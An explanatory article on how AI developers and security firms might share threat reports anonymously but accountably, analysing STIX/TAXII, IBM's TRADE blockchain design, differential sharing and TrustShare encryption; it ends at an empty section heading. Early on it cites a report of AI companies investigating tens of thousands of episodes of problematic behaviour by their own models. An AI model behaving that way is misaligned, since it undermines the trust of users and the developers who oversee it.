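# Anonymous but accountable sharing of threat reports: could a blockchain-enforced access policy work for AI developers?

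## What is shared, who must stay hidden, and who must answer for it

A threat report is a record of an attack, a misuse, a vulnerability or a suspicious actor, written so that others can defend themselves. Cybersecurity specialists call this material cyber threat intelligence (CTI), and organisations exchange it in large volumes. AI developers hold a good deal of it too, in records of people misusing their models, attacks on their systems and models that misbehave. Sharing these records can hurt the company that shares them. One possible solution from CTI research is a network where members use aliases, a program controls who may read each report, and a group of trusted organisations can unmask a member who abuses the system. The network would run on a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations maintain together.

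Suppose a developer bans forty accounts that one group has been using to write phishing emails. Its rivals would like the details, because the group has probably opened accounts with them too, and a list of email addresses and payment records would let them check in an afternoon. But the report may also show that the model wrote phishing emails for three weeks before anyone noticed. It may quote users' conversations, including those of a student whose account was banned by mistake. A careful reader could also work out how the developer caught the group, for example by noticing that all forty accounts paid through the same reseller. If the group finds out, it will spread its payments across many resellers next time.

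The material to be shared includes problematic behaviour by the models themselves as well as misuse by customers. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of such behaviour by the companies' models, and that most of these episodes had caused no known real-world harm. Safety engineers distinguish incidents, which cause harm, from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Both are worth reporting to competitors, but they are embarrassing for the developer involved.

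### Three things people call a source

When someone asks a sharing network to protect its sources, "sources" can mean the contributor, which is the organisation that supplied the report. It can also mean people, either the users whose messages appear in the data or an employee or outsider who tipped off the company. Or it can mean the detection method, which is the rule or signal the company used to find the problem.

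Protecting one of these does little for the others. If the developer in the phishing case removes its own name, the report still contains the users' conversations. Replacing the conversations with a summary protects the users better, but a summary that mentions the reseller reveals the method. Even if the developer also leaves out the reseller, the report may still point to the contributor, because only one company sells the feature that the group misused. Encryption doesn't fully solve this, because observers can still draw inferences from a report's timing and size, which *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) calls traffic analysis. For example, a report that appears the morning after one company's well-publicised incident would probably be traced to that company.

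Each kind of information must also be kept from different people. A contributor mostly worries about being identified by customers, journalists, regulators and rivals. It must keep a detection method from attackers, but might not mind a rival's security team knowing it. Users have reason to want their conversations kept from all of these groups.

### What a report contains, and how it travels

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the usual reference on the subject, was published by the US standards institute NIST as SP 800-150 and sorts threat information into five types. Indicators are traces that suggest an attack, such as the network address of a server that controls malware, the subject line of a malicious email, or the hash of a harmful file (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file changes). Tactics, techniques and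 procedures describe how an attacker behaves, from broad habits down to the order of steps. Security alerts are brief notices about current vulnerabilities. Threat intelligence reports are prose documents with analysis and context. Tool configurations are instructions for setting up the recipient's own defences, such as which filter rules to install.

Most of what is shared is raw indicators. Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, cite a survey that counted over 250 million indicators a day across sharing platforms, and compare the recipient's task to finding a needle in a haystack. Raw indicators are probably worth less for AI misuse, because a banned group can get new email addresses in minutes, while its way of working changes more slowly. Unfortunately, a description of how the group works is also the part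 of a report most likely to show how the developer caught it.

Contributors need a common format so that software can read their reports. They usually use Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), which the standards body OASIS (2021) maintains. Version 2.1 defines eighteen kinds of high-level object, including indicator, threat actor, vulnerability and report, as well as objects for simple facts, such as the existence of a file or a connection between two addresses. Relationship objects link these into a graph. For example, one can connect an indicator to a piece of malware, and a "sighting" records that somebody else has seen it too. An object can also carry a marking that sets out how recipients may share and use it, but the marking is only a label, and nothing technical stops a recipient from ignoring it.

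TAXII, short for Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information, is the companion protocol that moves STIX objects between computers. OASIS members approved version 2.1 of both standards on 10 June 2021. According to OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII*, a TAXII server keeps objects in collections and exchanges them over ordinary encrypted web connections. An operator can group the collections to suit a particular circle of members who trust each other.

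STIX already offers a simple kind of anonymity. Each object has a field for its creator, but documentation from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, says that creators who want to remain anonymous may leave it out, in which case the object's origin is undefined. This hides only the contributor's name. The format's designers also used the word "source" in several ways. *Kinds of Sources*, a message one of them sent to an OASIS mailing list in February 2016, lists what colleagues were calling a source: the creator of a record (a person, an organisation or a program), a matching record in another system, a bibliographic reference, and a link to another object. The list does not include the people in the data or the detection method.

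### Why organisations hold back

Formats have existed for years and organisations still share less than they could. Johnson and colleagues name nine obstacles. Five of them trouble contributors and recipients alike:

- trust between members takes regular contact to build and keep;
- incompatible formats waste the money that members spend on automation;
- sensitive information can escape, with legal and financial consequences;
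- governments classify some of what they know, and many employees have no clearance to read it;
- sharing takes staff and tools, and a high volume of reports can swamp them.

Recipients also need systems that can take in outside information, and must judge whether a report is correct and relevant before acting on it. Contributors' own lawyers and executives may restrict what leaves the company. The blockchain designs focus most on removing the ninth obstacle, "limiting attribution".

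A company may belong openly to a sharing group and still want to keep its name off its reports. Anonymity reduces the risk to its reputation, so it may share more, but readers have less confidence in the reports. They also can't tell whether three unsigned reports about the same phishing group came from three companies or one.

According to the guide, security logs can be sensitive because they may expose what an organisation can detect, and attackers respond by changing their timing, target or method, which Johnson and colleagues call threat shifting. The same concern applies directly to AI developers.

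Incentives make this worse. A contributor risks losing customers who conclude that it is insecure, sparing competitors much of the expense of finding a fix, and giving away trade secrets, while a recipient risks almost nothing by reading. Dunnett and colleagues expect some members who could contribute to free ride by only reading, and the remaining contributors to cut back as they get less in return. They also describe two ways to abuse a network with false reports. An attacker could plant a detection rule that makes recipients' systems flag legitimate traffic, or could bury a true report under invented ones. They offer both as thought experiments, without recorded cases. Among AI developers, a false report could also lead a rival to ban its own paying customers.

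### Hiding a name without losing it

Networks can treat a member's name in several ways, and writers on the subject often call all of them anonymous.

Cooper and colleagues define anonymity as an observer's inability to pick somebody out from a set of others, called the anonymity set. Suppose six developers share reports and one posts an unsigned report. An outsider who thinks each developer equally likely to have written it has a one in six chance of guessing right. Now suppose the report concerns cloned voices, and only two of the six sell a voice model. The outsider's chance rises to one in two. The other company that sells a voice model knows it did not write the report, so it knows who did. Six is a realistic number because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a sharing agreement among six AI developers.

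Pseudonymity means acting under a stable alias. For example, readers would not know who "Member 17" is, but they could see that its last nine reports were accurate. The US cybersecurity agency CISA moved its indicator-sharing service towards pseudonymity after anonymised submissions had all appeared to come from a single organisation. The drawback is that an alias links a member's reports. Each new report adds a clue to the member's identity, and a reader who works out who wrote one report then knows who wrote the rest.

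Confidentiality means that a trusted party knows the developer's name and keeps it secret. For example, the developer might send a signed report to a clearing house, a central body that removes the identifying details and passes on the rest.

Accountability is the ability to tie an action to an organisation afterwards and impose a consequence. If Member 17's report was false and two rivals banned innocent customers because of it, the network can identify the company behind Member 17 and expel it or leave it to face a lawsuit. Readers can do as much damage as contributors, for instance by leaking a report to a journalist or handing it to their own sales team, but discussions of accountability in CTI mostly focus on contributors.

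Anonymity and accountability conflict because accountability requires that somebody can link an action to an organisation, which anonymity rules out. A network can hide the organisation's name from readers but leave it with a registrar, a trusted organisation that admits members and can link an alias to a real identity. Revealing that identity is called opening. Dunnett and colleagues call the relationship between privacy, trust and accountability paradoxical, which is a bit strong, because the name doesn't have to stay hidden from everyone. *Trusted Anonymous Data Exchange* (Allouche, Longo and colleagues, 2021) describes TRADE, a design that works along these lines with several registrars. Its members are pseudonymous to one another, but a registrar knows their identities in confidence, so the design provides less anonymity than the title suggests.

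A network could punish an alias without knowing the real name behind it, but only if the company cannot rejoin under a new alias. Somebody, or some cryptographic check, has to stop one organisation from registering twice.

### A database with one owner and a ledger with several

The simplest way to run this is for one organization to operate a database. The operator can change or delete a record with a single command, and the members have to trust its account of who read what.

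A blockchain spreads that job across a network of computers. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), another NIST publication, describes how participants sign each entry with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Computers on the network collect the entries into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its block's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and anyone with a copy can see the mismatch. Participants can read entries and add new ones. They correct a mistake by adding a later entry, and the original stays in place.

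Only approved organisations can add blocks to a permissioned blockchain, whereas anyone can add them to Bitcoin's. A permissioned network can also restrict who reads the ledger. Because its members have established their identities and can be expelled for misbehaving, they can usually agree on new blocks without the heavy computation that Bitcoin needs.

A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. Every computer that runs it must get the same result from the same input, and the ledger records the result. The obvious use for threat reports is to enforce an access policy, the conditions a recipient must meet before it may read a report. For example, a contributor might open its phishing report only to members that have supplied three reports this year. The contract would count the reports, and no administrator could secretly make an exception. But the contract cannot look anything up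 outside the ledger, so if a policy admits only AI developers, some person or organisation has to identify them for the contract.

Yaga and colleagues warn that using a blockchain still requires trust. The owner or consortium behind a permissioned blockchain can replace any number of blocks, and a rogue administrator may be able to shut members out or rewrite the history. Putting a false report on the ledger does not make it true. A valid signature proves that someone holds a key, but not which company they belong to. Personal data is a poor fit for a record that nobody can erase. They also mention a flowchart by two computer scientists at ETH Zürich for deciding whether a project needs a blockchain, on which most paths end at "no". The case for a blockchain is strongest where organisations want a common record but do not trust any single member or outsider to keep it.

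### Five questions for any sharing arrangement

These apply to a blockchain, a clearing house or a mailing list alike.

1. Who is hidden from whom? The answer has to name both the source (contributor, people or detection method) and the observer, since a design can hide a company from its rivals and expose it completely to a registrar.
2. Who can open an identity? It might be one registrar, several acting together, or a court, and the grounds for opening matter as much as the number of people who must agree.
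3. What stops false reports and free riding? Possible answers include checks before publication, a reputation attached to an alias, fees, and a rule that members must contribute before they read.
4. What limits use after a recipient has read the report? An access policy governs the moment of reading. After that the recipient has the text and can copy it, and what restrains it is contract, law or the fear of expulsion.
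5. What must members trust? Candidates are the registrars, the people who wrote the smart contracts, the companies that run the computers, and whoever vouches that a report is true.

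## TRADE: two blockchains that separate identity from activity

An access policy depends on facts about the reader, and a few facts can be enough to identify it. Suppose a contributor will show a report only to banks that have more than 10,000 employees and have shared reports before. If the program that checks these conditions keeps a bank's size and sharing record next to its alias, where other members can see them, those members may work out the bank's name.

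The IBM patent *Threat information sharing based on blockchain* (Allouche, Margalit and colleagues, 2023) has this weakness. It describes a network with one blockchain, on which every member acts under an alias. Each alias comes with the member's number of employees, headquarters location and a score for the reports it has shared. The same blockchain records permissions to read reports, so a rival that recognises a bank by its size and city could also find out what the bank has been reading about. In a network of six AI developers, the number of employees would probably be enough to identify each one.

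Yair Allouche, the first inventor on the patent, later worked with other colleagues at IBM and at universities on a design with two blockchains. *TRADE* (Allouche, Tapas and colleagues, 2021) records facts about members on an identity blockchain and members' actions on an activity blockchain. The reports themselves stay on ordinary TAXII servers. A member crosses from one blockchain to the other with a badge, a short record confirming that the holder of a certain key meets a certain policy, without giving the holder's name or profile.

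### Joining the network

To join, a company sends a registrar a profile with its name, number of employees, annual revenue and headquarters location, which the registrar checks outside the blockchain. If the details are correct, the registrar stores the profile on the identity blockchain and creates an alias for the company. The alias has its own short profile, which includes a public key, descriptive tags, the member's record of contributions and the name of the registrar that issued it. The registrar keeps a record of which company has which alias in its local database.

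On the activity blockchain, the company can use a series of temporary keys, each of which looks like a different participant to other members. Allouche and colleagues use "pseudo-identity" for both the alias and the temporary keys, which makes parts of the design hard to follow.

Five smart contracts do most of the work:

| Contract | Blockchain | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identity | Sets the terms on which registrars can expose a member, expel it or add a violation note to its profile |
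| Policy management | Identity | Stores access policies, which only their owners can change or delete |
| Policy validator | Identity | Compares a member's profile with a policy and issues a badge |
| Permission | Activity | Checks badges against a report's policy and issues a token for reading it |
| Data management | Activity | Keeps a searchable entry for each report |

The policies use attribute-based access control, which sets conditions a reader must meet, where an older system might list the names of everyone allowed to open a file. A contributor can therefore admit companies it has never heard of, without learning their names. A policy can join conditions with "and" or "or". For example, it might require that the reader be a bank and that it either have contributed three reports or have its headquarters in the same country. Conditions can also concern the report or the circumstances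 of the request.

### One request from start to finish

Say a payment company has found malware that steals bank logins. It wants to show the record only to banks that contribute to the network.

1. The payment company uploads the record to a TAXII server. Under a temporary key, it also publishes an entry on the activity blockchain. The entry contains the access policy and can include keywords such as "financial malware", a hash of the record and the address of the server.

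2. A bank finds the entry through a keyword search or a notification. It sees that readers must satisfy policy 12, which requires "a bank that has contributed at least three reports".

3. The bank turns to the identity blockchain and requests a badge for policy 12. It uses its real-identity credentials for this, and names one of its temporary keys, K, in the request. The policy validator compares policy 12 with the bank's profile. If the bank qualifies, the contract stores a badge with an identification number, the key K, the number of the policy and a flag that shows whether the badge is still valid.

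4. The bank switches to the activity blockchain, where it acts as K. It asks for permission to read the record and supplies a reference to its badge. The permission contract fetches the badge from the identity blockchain and checks it. It then stores an access token, which contains K, the operation that K may perform and an expiry time, and returns a pointer to the token.

5. The bank sends the pointer to the TAXII server, along with its request and a signature that only the holder of K could have made. The server fetches the token from the activity blockchain, checks the signature against K, and checks that the token covers the request. Then it sends the record.

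6. The bank computes a hash of the file it received and compares it with the hash in the entry.

A token can cover only part of the record. In the patent's example, a member asks for every communication with one network address and receives only those from a certain period. If the hashes in step 6 match, the bank knows that the file is the one the payment company published, but not whether its contents are correct.

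The payment company can look up every token the contract has issued for its record. It sees that K belongs to a bank with at least three contributions, but not which bank. The bank sees only the temporary key that published the entry.

Allouche and colleagues package the blockchain steps as add-on software, so members can keep their existing TAXII clients and servers. They suggest running the add-ons inside secure hardware, because the add-ons hold the member's secret keys.

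Readers can set conditions too. A bank might write a consumption policy that accepts reports only from financial companies with a good reputation, which would protect it from worthless anonymous reports. But no step in the access procedure checks the payment company against such a policy. The patent did include a contract for this check, which compared the policies of every pair of members in both directions.

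### How registrars unmask a member

Suppose the payment company believes that K has broken the network's rules. It reports the key to the registrars, who decide whether a violation took place. The registration contract sets how many of them must agree, and Allouche and colleagues give the example of "more than x registrars". If there are seven registrars and x is four, five would have to agree before anyone reveals the name. The registrars could also expel the member or add a violation note to its profile.

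Registrars have no operations of their own on the activity blockchain. They are supposed to wait until a member brings them a key, and they cannot search through what everyone has read. This sensibly divides power between the registrars, who know names, and the members, who know what happened.

The contract counts the votes but doesn't control access to the bank's name. The registrar that admitted the bank has the name in its own database and can reveal it without a vote. If the other six registrars voted to expose the bank and this one refused, or had lost its database, the vote might achieve nothing.

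Dunnett and colleagues consider TRADE the most comprehensive attempt to balance privacy, trust and accountability, but object that a single trusted authority can reveal any contributor's identity. Allouche and colleagues say that TRADE does not rely on a single trusted third party. Dunnett and colleagues are closer to right, although "any contributor" may go too far, because with several registrars, each would know only the members it had admitted. A number written into a contract can't stop a registrar from revealing those members. The registrars would need threshold cryptography, which splits the ability to reveal an identity among them so that too small a group cannot do it.

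### Karma, reputation and the trouble with fresh keys

TRADE discourages free riding with a kind of currency called karma. Members earn it when they share a report and spend it when they read one, so a company that only reads will eventually run out. In an article for IBM's Security Intelligence website, Allouche and a co-author describe a reputation system that works alongside karma. Readers can give a flawed report a bad rating, which lowers the contributor's reputation. A contributor whose reputation falls below a certain level loses access to critical reports. Readers earn a discount on future reports by submitting ratings.

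The patent's version is closer to a market. The contributor sets an opening price in tokens, readers' ratings raise or lower it, and members can transfer tokens to each other for their own reasons. Allouche and colleagues describe karma in TRADE as non-monetary, so a rich company should not be able to buy access.

Karma may deter companies from withholding reports they could share, but it also penalises members with little to report. A small AI developer with a good security team might find only two misuse campaigns a year because it has few users. It would earn little karma, even though a report from a larger rival could be very valuable to it. Awarding karma for every report also gives members a reason to split one finding into several reports.

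The defence against bad data depends on readers noticing bad reports. Dunnett and colleagues call reliable detection of false reports an open problem, and note that a reputation system is only as accurate as the method used to validate reports. TRADE's discount slightly worsens readers' incentives, because they get it for submitting any rating, accurate or not. A busy analyst could give every report four stars and collect the discount.

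Reputation is also hard to reconcile with temporary keys, because the contract attaches a reputation to a blockchain address and a new address has no history. Suppose the bank has earned thirty units of karma and a good reputation under key A, and now wants to read a sensitive report under key B. If it keeps using A, other members can link everything it has done. If it moves the karma to B, the transfer on the ledger would connect the two keys. Allouche and colleagues present reputation and karma as additions to the main design and don't resolve this conflict.

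### The cost of a badge for every key

Temporary keys also create work for the identity blockchain. A company that uses N keys and needs k badges per key between changes to its profile has to generate k × N badges. For example, a bank that needs to satisfy six policies with each of 20 keys would generate 120 badges. Each badge requires a transaction, a run of the policy validator and a new entry on the ledger.

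Any change to the company's profile cancels all its badges. If the bank moves its headquarters, it has to generate up to 120 badges again. A policy like "at least three reports" would require the profile to include the record of contributions, so each new contribution would also cancel the badges. A bank that contributed every week would change its profile 52 times a year and could need 6,240 badges. The members that contributed most often would have to regenerate their badges most often.

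Allouche and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the number of badges. Contributors can reuse one another's policies, which lowers k. Reuse also helps anonymity, because a badge for a widely used policy fits many companies and so avoids the risk of a policy that only one bank satisfies, which would identify that bank. Members can also use fewer keys. With five keys the bank would need only 30 badges, but each key would cover four times as much of its activity, giving a curious rival more linked activity to analyze.

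### What IBM tested and what it built

The main evidence for TRADE is a computer check of its procedures. Allouche and colleagues described the procedures in TLA+, a language for specifying a system as a set of states and the permitted steps between them. They then used a program called TLC to explore the states the system could reach and check for broken rules and states with no permitted next step. The check covered registering a company, creating a policy, publishing a report and gaining access to a report, as well as a failed registration and a failed badge check.

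TLC found 8,547 states when it checked publishing a report, the largest run, but only 1,922 were distinct because it can reach the same state by several routes. It found 660 states (287 distinct) for policy creation and 57 (25 distinct) for successful registration. An ordinary computer with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory was enough. Allouche and colleagues report that the system always ended in a safe and consistent state, and conclude that the scheme is "error-free".

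This conclusion is too broad. The model reduces the difficult parts (a registrar verifying a profile, a badge being valid, a server accepting a token) to functions that succeed or fail. It assumes a secure channel between members and registrars, and contains no attacker. The four procedures don't include unmasking or expelling a member, so TLC never tested the part of TRADE that is supposed to provide accountability.

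A search for deadlocks also can't show that the bank is anonymous. A deadlock is a fault in a single run, such as a bank waiting forever for a token. Establishing anonymity requires comparing a run in which Bank A reads the record with one in which Bank B does, and showing that an observer can't tell them apart. TLC checked whether the procedures finished properly and didn't make this comparison, so a version of TRADE that printed the bank's real name on every token could pass the same check.

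TRADE's performance is also uncertain, because Allouche and colleagues provide the badge formula but report no measurements of how long a request takes or how many requests the network can handle. Such measurements are feasible, and *Secure and Efficient Exchange of Threat Information Using Blockchain Technology*, which describes another system built on TAXII and blockchain software, includes the overhead for participants among its research questions. TRADE's access procedure involves two blockchains and a server, so the delay could matter when an attack is moving quickly.

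IBM built a running instance of TRADE, and the preprint includes two screenshots from it, one of a dashboard and one of a threat report in STIX format that members can work on together. The idea goes back at least to March 2017, when Barlow, a vice president at IBM Security, presented it to a US Senate committee in *Statement for the Record* (Barlow, 2017). He said that a blockchain could preserve a source's reputation without revealing the source's identity. He also wanted the government to help certify participants' identities, a job that TRADE later gave to registrars.

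In the Security Intelligence article, Allouche and the co-author describe TRADE in the present tense as an IBM network that lets members exchange information. They credit IBM's security laboratory in Be'er Sheva, Israel, with the invention, but name no member, customer or registrar. Allouche, Margalit and colleagues applied for their patent in May 2019 and received it in January 2023. The TRADE preprint appeared in March 2021 and ends with the hope that universities and companies will build on the design. Ben-Gurion University, which also took part, still lists it as a preprint.

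There is no public sign that anyone used TRADE beyond IBM's prototype. (TradeLens, IBM's blockchain for shipping records, was a separate system.) So nobody knows whether real competitors would trust the registrars, or whether karma would persuade them to share. The lack of public evidence doesn't show that the design would fail, since companies abandon prototypes for many reasons.

### Who can connect a company to its activity

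Allouche and colleagues claim that nobody can link a profile to its activity "without compromising the whole network". They argue that an attacker would need access to both blockchains, and would have to take control of more than two thirds of the registrars to compromise the identity blockchain. They think this is unlikely because registrars have a stake in the network working properly.

Two thirds is a reasonable figure for an attacker who wants to change the ledger. Many permissioned blockchains can tolerate a minority of dishonest computers, so a single registrar couldn't add a false profile by itself. But an attacker only needs to read one copy of the ledger to unmask a bank.

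The preprint also gives two accounts of where the list of names and aliases is stored. In the registration procedure, each registrar keeps it in a local database, away from the blockchain, so a thief who breaks into one registrar's database can unmask the members that registrar admitted. In the security argument, registrars store it on the identity blockchain, so each registrar that keeps a full copy of the ledger can unmask everyone. In neither case does unmasking require two thirds of the registrars. An alias's profile also includes the name of the registrar that issued it, so a thief who can read it would know which database to attack.

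Badges create another link between the bank and its temporary key, K. When the bank requests a badge, it identifies itself with its real credentials and names K in the same message, so the computers that process the message can match the bank to the key.

IBM built TRADE on Hyperledger Fabric, widely used software for permissioned blockchains, and Fabric does not hide such requests by default. Iasenovets, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bringing Private Reads to Hyperledger Fabric via Private Information Retrieval* that the computers running Fabric's smart contracts have access to everything a member puts in a request and every item the contract reads to answer it. They also point out that blockchains mainly protect the integrity of data and do much less for the privacy of the people requesting it.

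The badge omits the bank's name, but the system has to cancel all of a company's badges when its profile changes, so it must keep some record of which badges belong to which company. The cancellations may also help other members identify a badge's owner. If keys K, L and M all lose their badges on the same afternoon, anyone who can see the validity flags could guess that one company owns all three. If a bank announced a change of headquarters that morning, they might guess that the bank is the owner.

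Fabric has tools that could help. It can restrict a ledger to a smaller group of organisations, or restrict who stores certain data, but the computers inside the group can still read the requests. It can also run contracts inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the computer's operator can't inspect. Members would then have to trust the hardware and the system that verifies it.

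Iasenovets and colleagues propose private information retrieval instead. A member encrypts its choice of record, the computer runs a calculation on the encrypted choice and the whole database, and only the member can decrypt the answer. This hides the member's choice from the computer. In their prototype, a private read took 113 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for most purposes. However, their largest configuration held 512 records of 64 bytes each. A record that size can hold a file hash or a network address, but not a description of how an attacker works.

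Private reads would also solve only part of TRADE's problem. They could hide which entry a bank looks up in a small database, but they apply only to requests that leave the ledger unchanged. A badge request adds a record to the ledger, so the link between the bank and K would remain.

The servers could also reveal who shared a report. An entry on the activity blockchain may include the address of the TAXII server that holds the report, so that readers can find it. If the payment company runs its own server, that address could identify the company, no matter how many temporary keys it uses. The members could share a server instead, but its operator would see uploads as well as downloads, and the network addresses they came from unless members took extra steps to hide those addresses. The members would then depend on a central party much like the one TRADE was supposed to remove.

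Separating identity from activity is probably most useful against an ordinary member who has no access to the registrars or the computers that run the network. This might be worth having for an AI developer that worries about rivals, but the protection is much weaker if those rivals also run the computers, as members of a permissioned blockchain often do.

### After the reader has the report

Allouche and colleagues' other security claim is that members can identify and expose an organisation that misbehaves. The contributor inspects the tokens for its report, notices unauthorised access and gives the key to the registrars.

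The permission contract issues tokens only to those who meet the policy. If it works, every reader listed on the ledger had permission. An authorised reader who copies the report and passes it on is more worrying. The ledger doesn't record that copying, because it happens on the reader's own computers.

Suppose nine members obtain tokens for the payment company's malware record, and two weeks later a journalist publishes it. The activity blockchain lists nine keys, all of which obtained access within the rules. The registrars could unmask all nine members, but that would expose at least eight companies that may have done nothing wrong, and it still wouldn't show who spoke to the journalist. If the registrars leave all nine hidden, the leak goes unpunished.

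The payment company could try to trace the leak by giving each reader a slightly different copy. But one hash can match only one version of a file, so the company would have to publish a separate entry for each reader or give up the hash check.

The list of tokens doesn't reliably show who has read a record. A token shows that K had permission to read it, but only the server's operator can tell whether K downloaded it. The server also controls the release of the file, so a dishonest operator or an intruder could give the record to somebody without a token, and the blockchain would contain no trace of it. Allouche and colleagues say that organisations "can fully control their data", but the contributor controls only who gets a token. Tightening the policy later or letting the tokens expire doesn't remove copies that readers have already made.

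The TRADE paper suggests a legal remedy. A contributor could attach terms of use to a report, and the ledger would store a digital signature from each reader who accepts them. An AI developer could require recipients to share a misuse report only with their security teams, and never with their sales staff. Companies normally negotiate such agreements before they share anything, which is difficult when neither side knows who the other is. With TRADE, they could agree to the terms when the recipient accesses the report.

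The signature would be useful evidence that the company behind K had accepted the terms. But to claim damages, the contributor would first need the registrars to reveal which company that is. The contributor would also have to prove that this company, and not one of the other eight readers, leaked the report.

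## Later blockchain designs: encrypted reports, partial disclosure and verification

A TRADE contributor can let a reader see only part of a record, but the reader can't check that part because the ledger holds a single hash of the whole file, which can't be recomputed from part of it. Whoever runs a TRADE server can also read the reports on it and pass them to anyone. Later designs address these problems by hashing a report in pieces, so that readers can check the pieces they have, or by encrypting it before it leaves the contributor.

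### Different parts for different readers

*A Trusted, Verifiable and Differential Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Framework using Blockchain* (Dunnett, Pal and colleagues, 2022) proposes "differential sharing". The contributor sorts a report into parts by sensitivity, and each recipient gets only the parts that the contributor trusts it with. The paper compares seven earlier blockchain designs, including TRADE, and concludes that each one either shares a report in full or not at all, or relies on fixed circles of trusted members. This is slightly unfair to TRADE, whose tokens can cover part of a record.

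The payment company from the TRADE example, which found malware that steals bank logins, could split its report like this:

| Part of the report | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the malicious files | Every member |
| Network addresses that the malware contacted | Banks and other payment companies |
| The version of the server software that the attackers broke into | Three banks that run the same software |
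| How the company's analysts noticed the theft | One bank it has worked with for years |

The company can draw these lines differently for each report. The exchange then has five steps:

1. The company hashes each sensitive part together with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. It publishes the hashes, the access policy and the harmless part on the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network of computers that store files under addresses calculated from their contents. It records the address and the type of threat on an Ethereum blockchain, and keeps the sensitive parts on its own computers.

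2. A bank requests access through a smart contract. It encrypts its credentials so that only the payment company can read them.

3. The payment company's software compares the credentials with the policy and decides which parts the bank may have.

4. The company encrypts those parts and their nonces for the bank, puts the result on IPFS and records its address on the blockchain.

5. The bank decrypts the parts, recomputes their hashes and compares them with the published ones.

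Without the nonces, a member that hadn't received the software version could guess it by hashing "version 4.1", "version 4.2" and so on until it found a match.

The hashes prevent a contributor from giving a competitor a doctored copy. If the payment company changed one digit of a network address before sending it to a rival, the hash wouldn't match. Splitting the report could also help trace a leak. If nine members received parts of the report but only three received the software version, the company has three suspects when a journalist publishes it. The hashes can't stop recipients from pooling their parts, though.

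The design is less private than TRADE was meant to be. A TRADE reader proves that it qualifies without revealing its name to the contributor, but here the bank sends its credentials, which can include proof of identity, directly to the payment company. An AI developer might not want a rival to know which attacks it is worried about. The design also has no registrar and no procedure for hiding a contributor's name or revealing it later.

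The smart contract doesn't enforce the access policy either. The contributor's own software decides in step 3, so the payment company could refuse a bank that qualifies. The ledger would show the bank's request, but the response is encrypted, so other members couldn't tell whether the bank received everything it should have.

### What the Ethereum test measured

Dunnett and colleagues built a proof of concept and measured its costs. Ethereum charges a fee for each operation, measured in a unit called gas. At the prices they treated as current, one complete exchange cost $3.53, of which $0.96 was for publishing the report. At the highest prices they considered, the same exchange would cost $771.73. They recommend a private Ethereum network, where the members can control the fees.

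They also say that the recipient pays the extra $2.57 for the request and the response. But the contributor sends the response, and on Ethereum the sender of a transaction pays for it. The contributor would therefore pay $1.11 per recipient, or $222 for a report that 200 members requested. This would add to the imbalance between contributors and readers.

Dunnett and colleagues tested two ways of hashing a report divided into parts, and both took less than 10 milliseconds. One method creates a hash for each part, while the other creates a hash for each bundle of parts so that a recipient needs only one comparison. On a small rented computer, with a 94-kilobyte sample report in 50 parts, creating the hashes took 0.89 milliseconds with separate hashes and 8.10 with bundles. Checking them took 0.36 and 0.26 milliseconds respectively. The test didn't include a person deciding which parts are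 sensitive, which would probably be the slow step. It used public sample data and artificial files, and no organisations exchanged reports.

### Encryption that checks attributes

*TrustShare* (Ali, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) builds the access policy into the encryption, using ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption. The contributor encrypts a report under a policy, and any member whose key has the right attributes can open it. The contributor doesn't need to know the readers in advance or answer their requests.

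Say the payment company chooses the policy "bank AND EU". An authority has already given each member a key that contains its attributes. A French bank has "bank" and "EU", an American bank has "bank" and "US", and an Italian insurer has "insurer" and "EU".

The payment company's software locks the report with a secret number and splits that number into two shares. Suppose the secret is 17 and the shares are 5 and 12, though real systems use much larger numbers. The software locks the 5 to "bank" and the 12 to "EU". The French bank can recover both shares, add them and open the report. The American bank gets only the 5, and the insurer gets only the 12. If the policy were "bank OR EU", the software would lock the full 17 to each attribute, and all three could open the report.

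The American bank and the Italian insurer have both attributes between them, so a good scheme has to stop them from combining their keys. It usually mixes a different random number into each member's key. That number masks the shares the key recovers, and the masks cancel only if both shares came from the same member's key.

TrustShare's published algorithm generates a separate key component for each attribute and doesn't mention this protection, but the algorithm is only an outline, so the software may include the protection. Ali and colleagues also describe the encryption inconsistently. The algorithm uses lattice mathematics, which cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers, but the security analysis relies on older mathematics and leaves quantum resistance for future work, so it is unclear which scheme they tested.

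TRADE's registrars know members' names, but whoever issues the keys in this design could read every report. The algorithm has one master key, and its holder can create a key with any attributes.

### Storage, and limits on time and place

The payment company encrypts the report, uploads it to IPFS and records its address on a Hyperledger Fabric ledger. Readers find the address on the ledger, fetch the file and decrypt it. The computers that store the file can't read it, which is an improvement on TRADE's servers.

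However, the contributor records its verified identity along with the address, so members that can read the ledger know who supplied the report. Ali and colleagues list ring signatures, which hide a signer among a group of possible signers, as an optional protection for contributors. But the scheme they cite hides the members that approve a transaction, and they don't explain how it would hide the contributor. As described, TrustShare does more to keep reports from outsiders than to make contributors anonymous.

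A contributor can also limit when and where members open a report. In one of Ali and colleagues' examples, only banks with a premium subscription and "Tier-1" compliance can read a fraud report, their keys expire after 24 hours, and decryption works only on devices in the EU. Another feature gives newer reports priority over older ones.

These limits seem to depend partly on the reader's equipment. The algorithm checks the time and location just before decryption, and a dishonest reader might give it a false time or location. Even an accurate check can't stop a bank from opening the report in Paris at noon and emailing the text to New York an hour later. Expiry is probably most useful against someone who steals a key months later, provided the cryptography, and not just the software, enforces the date.

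### How fast TrustShare runs

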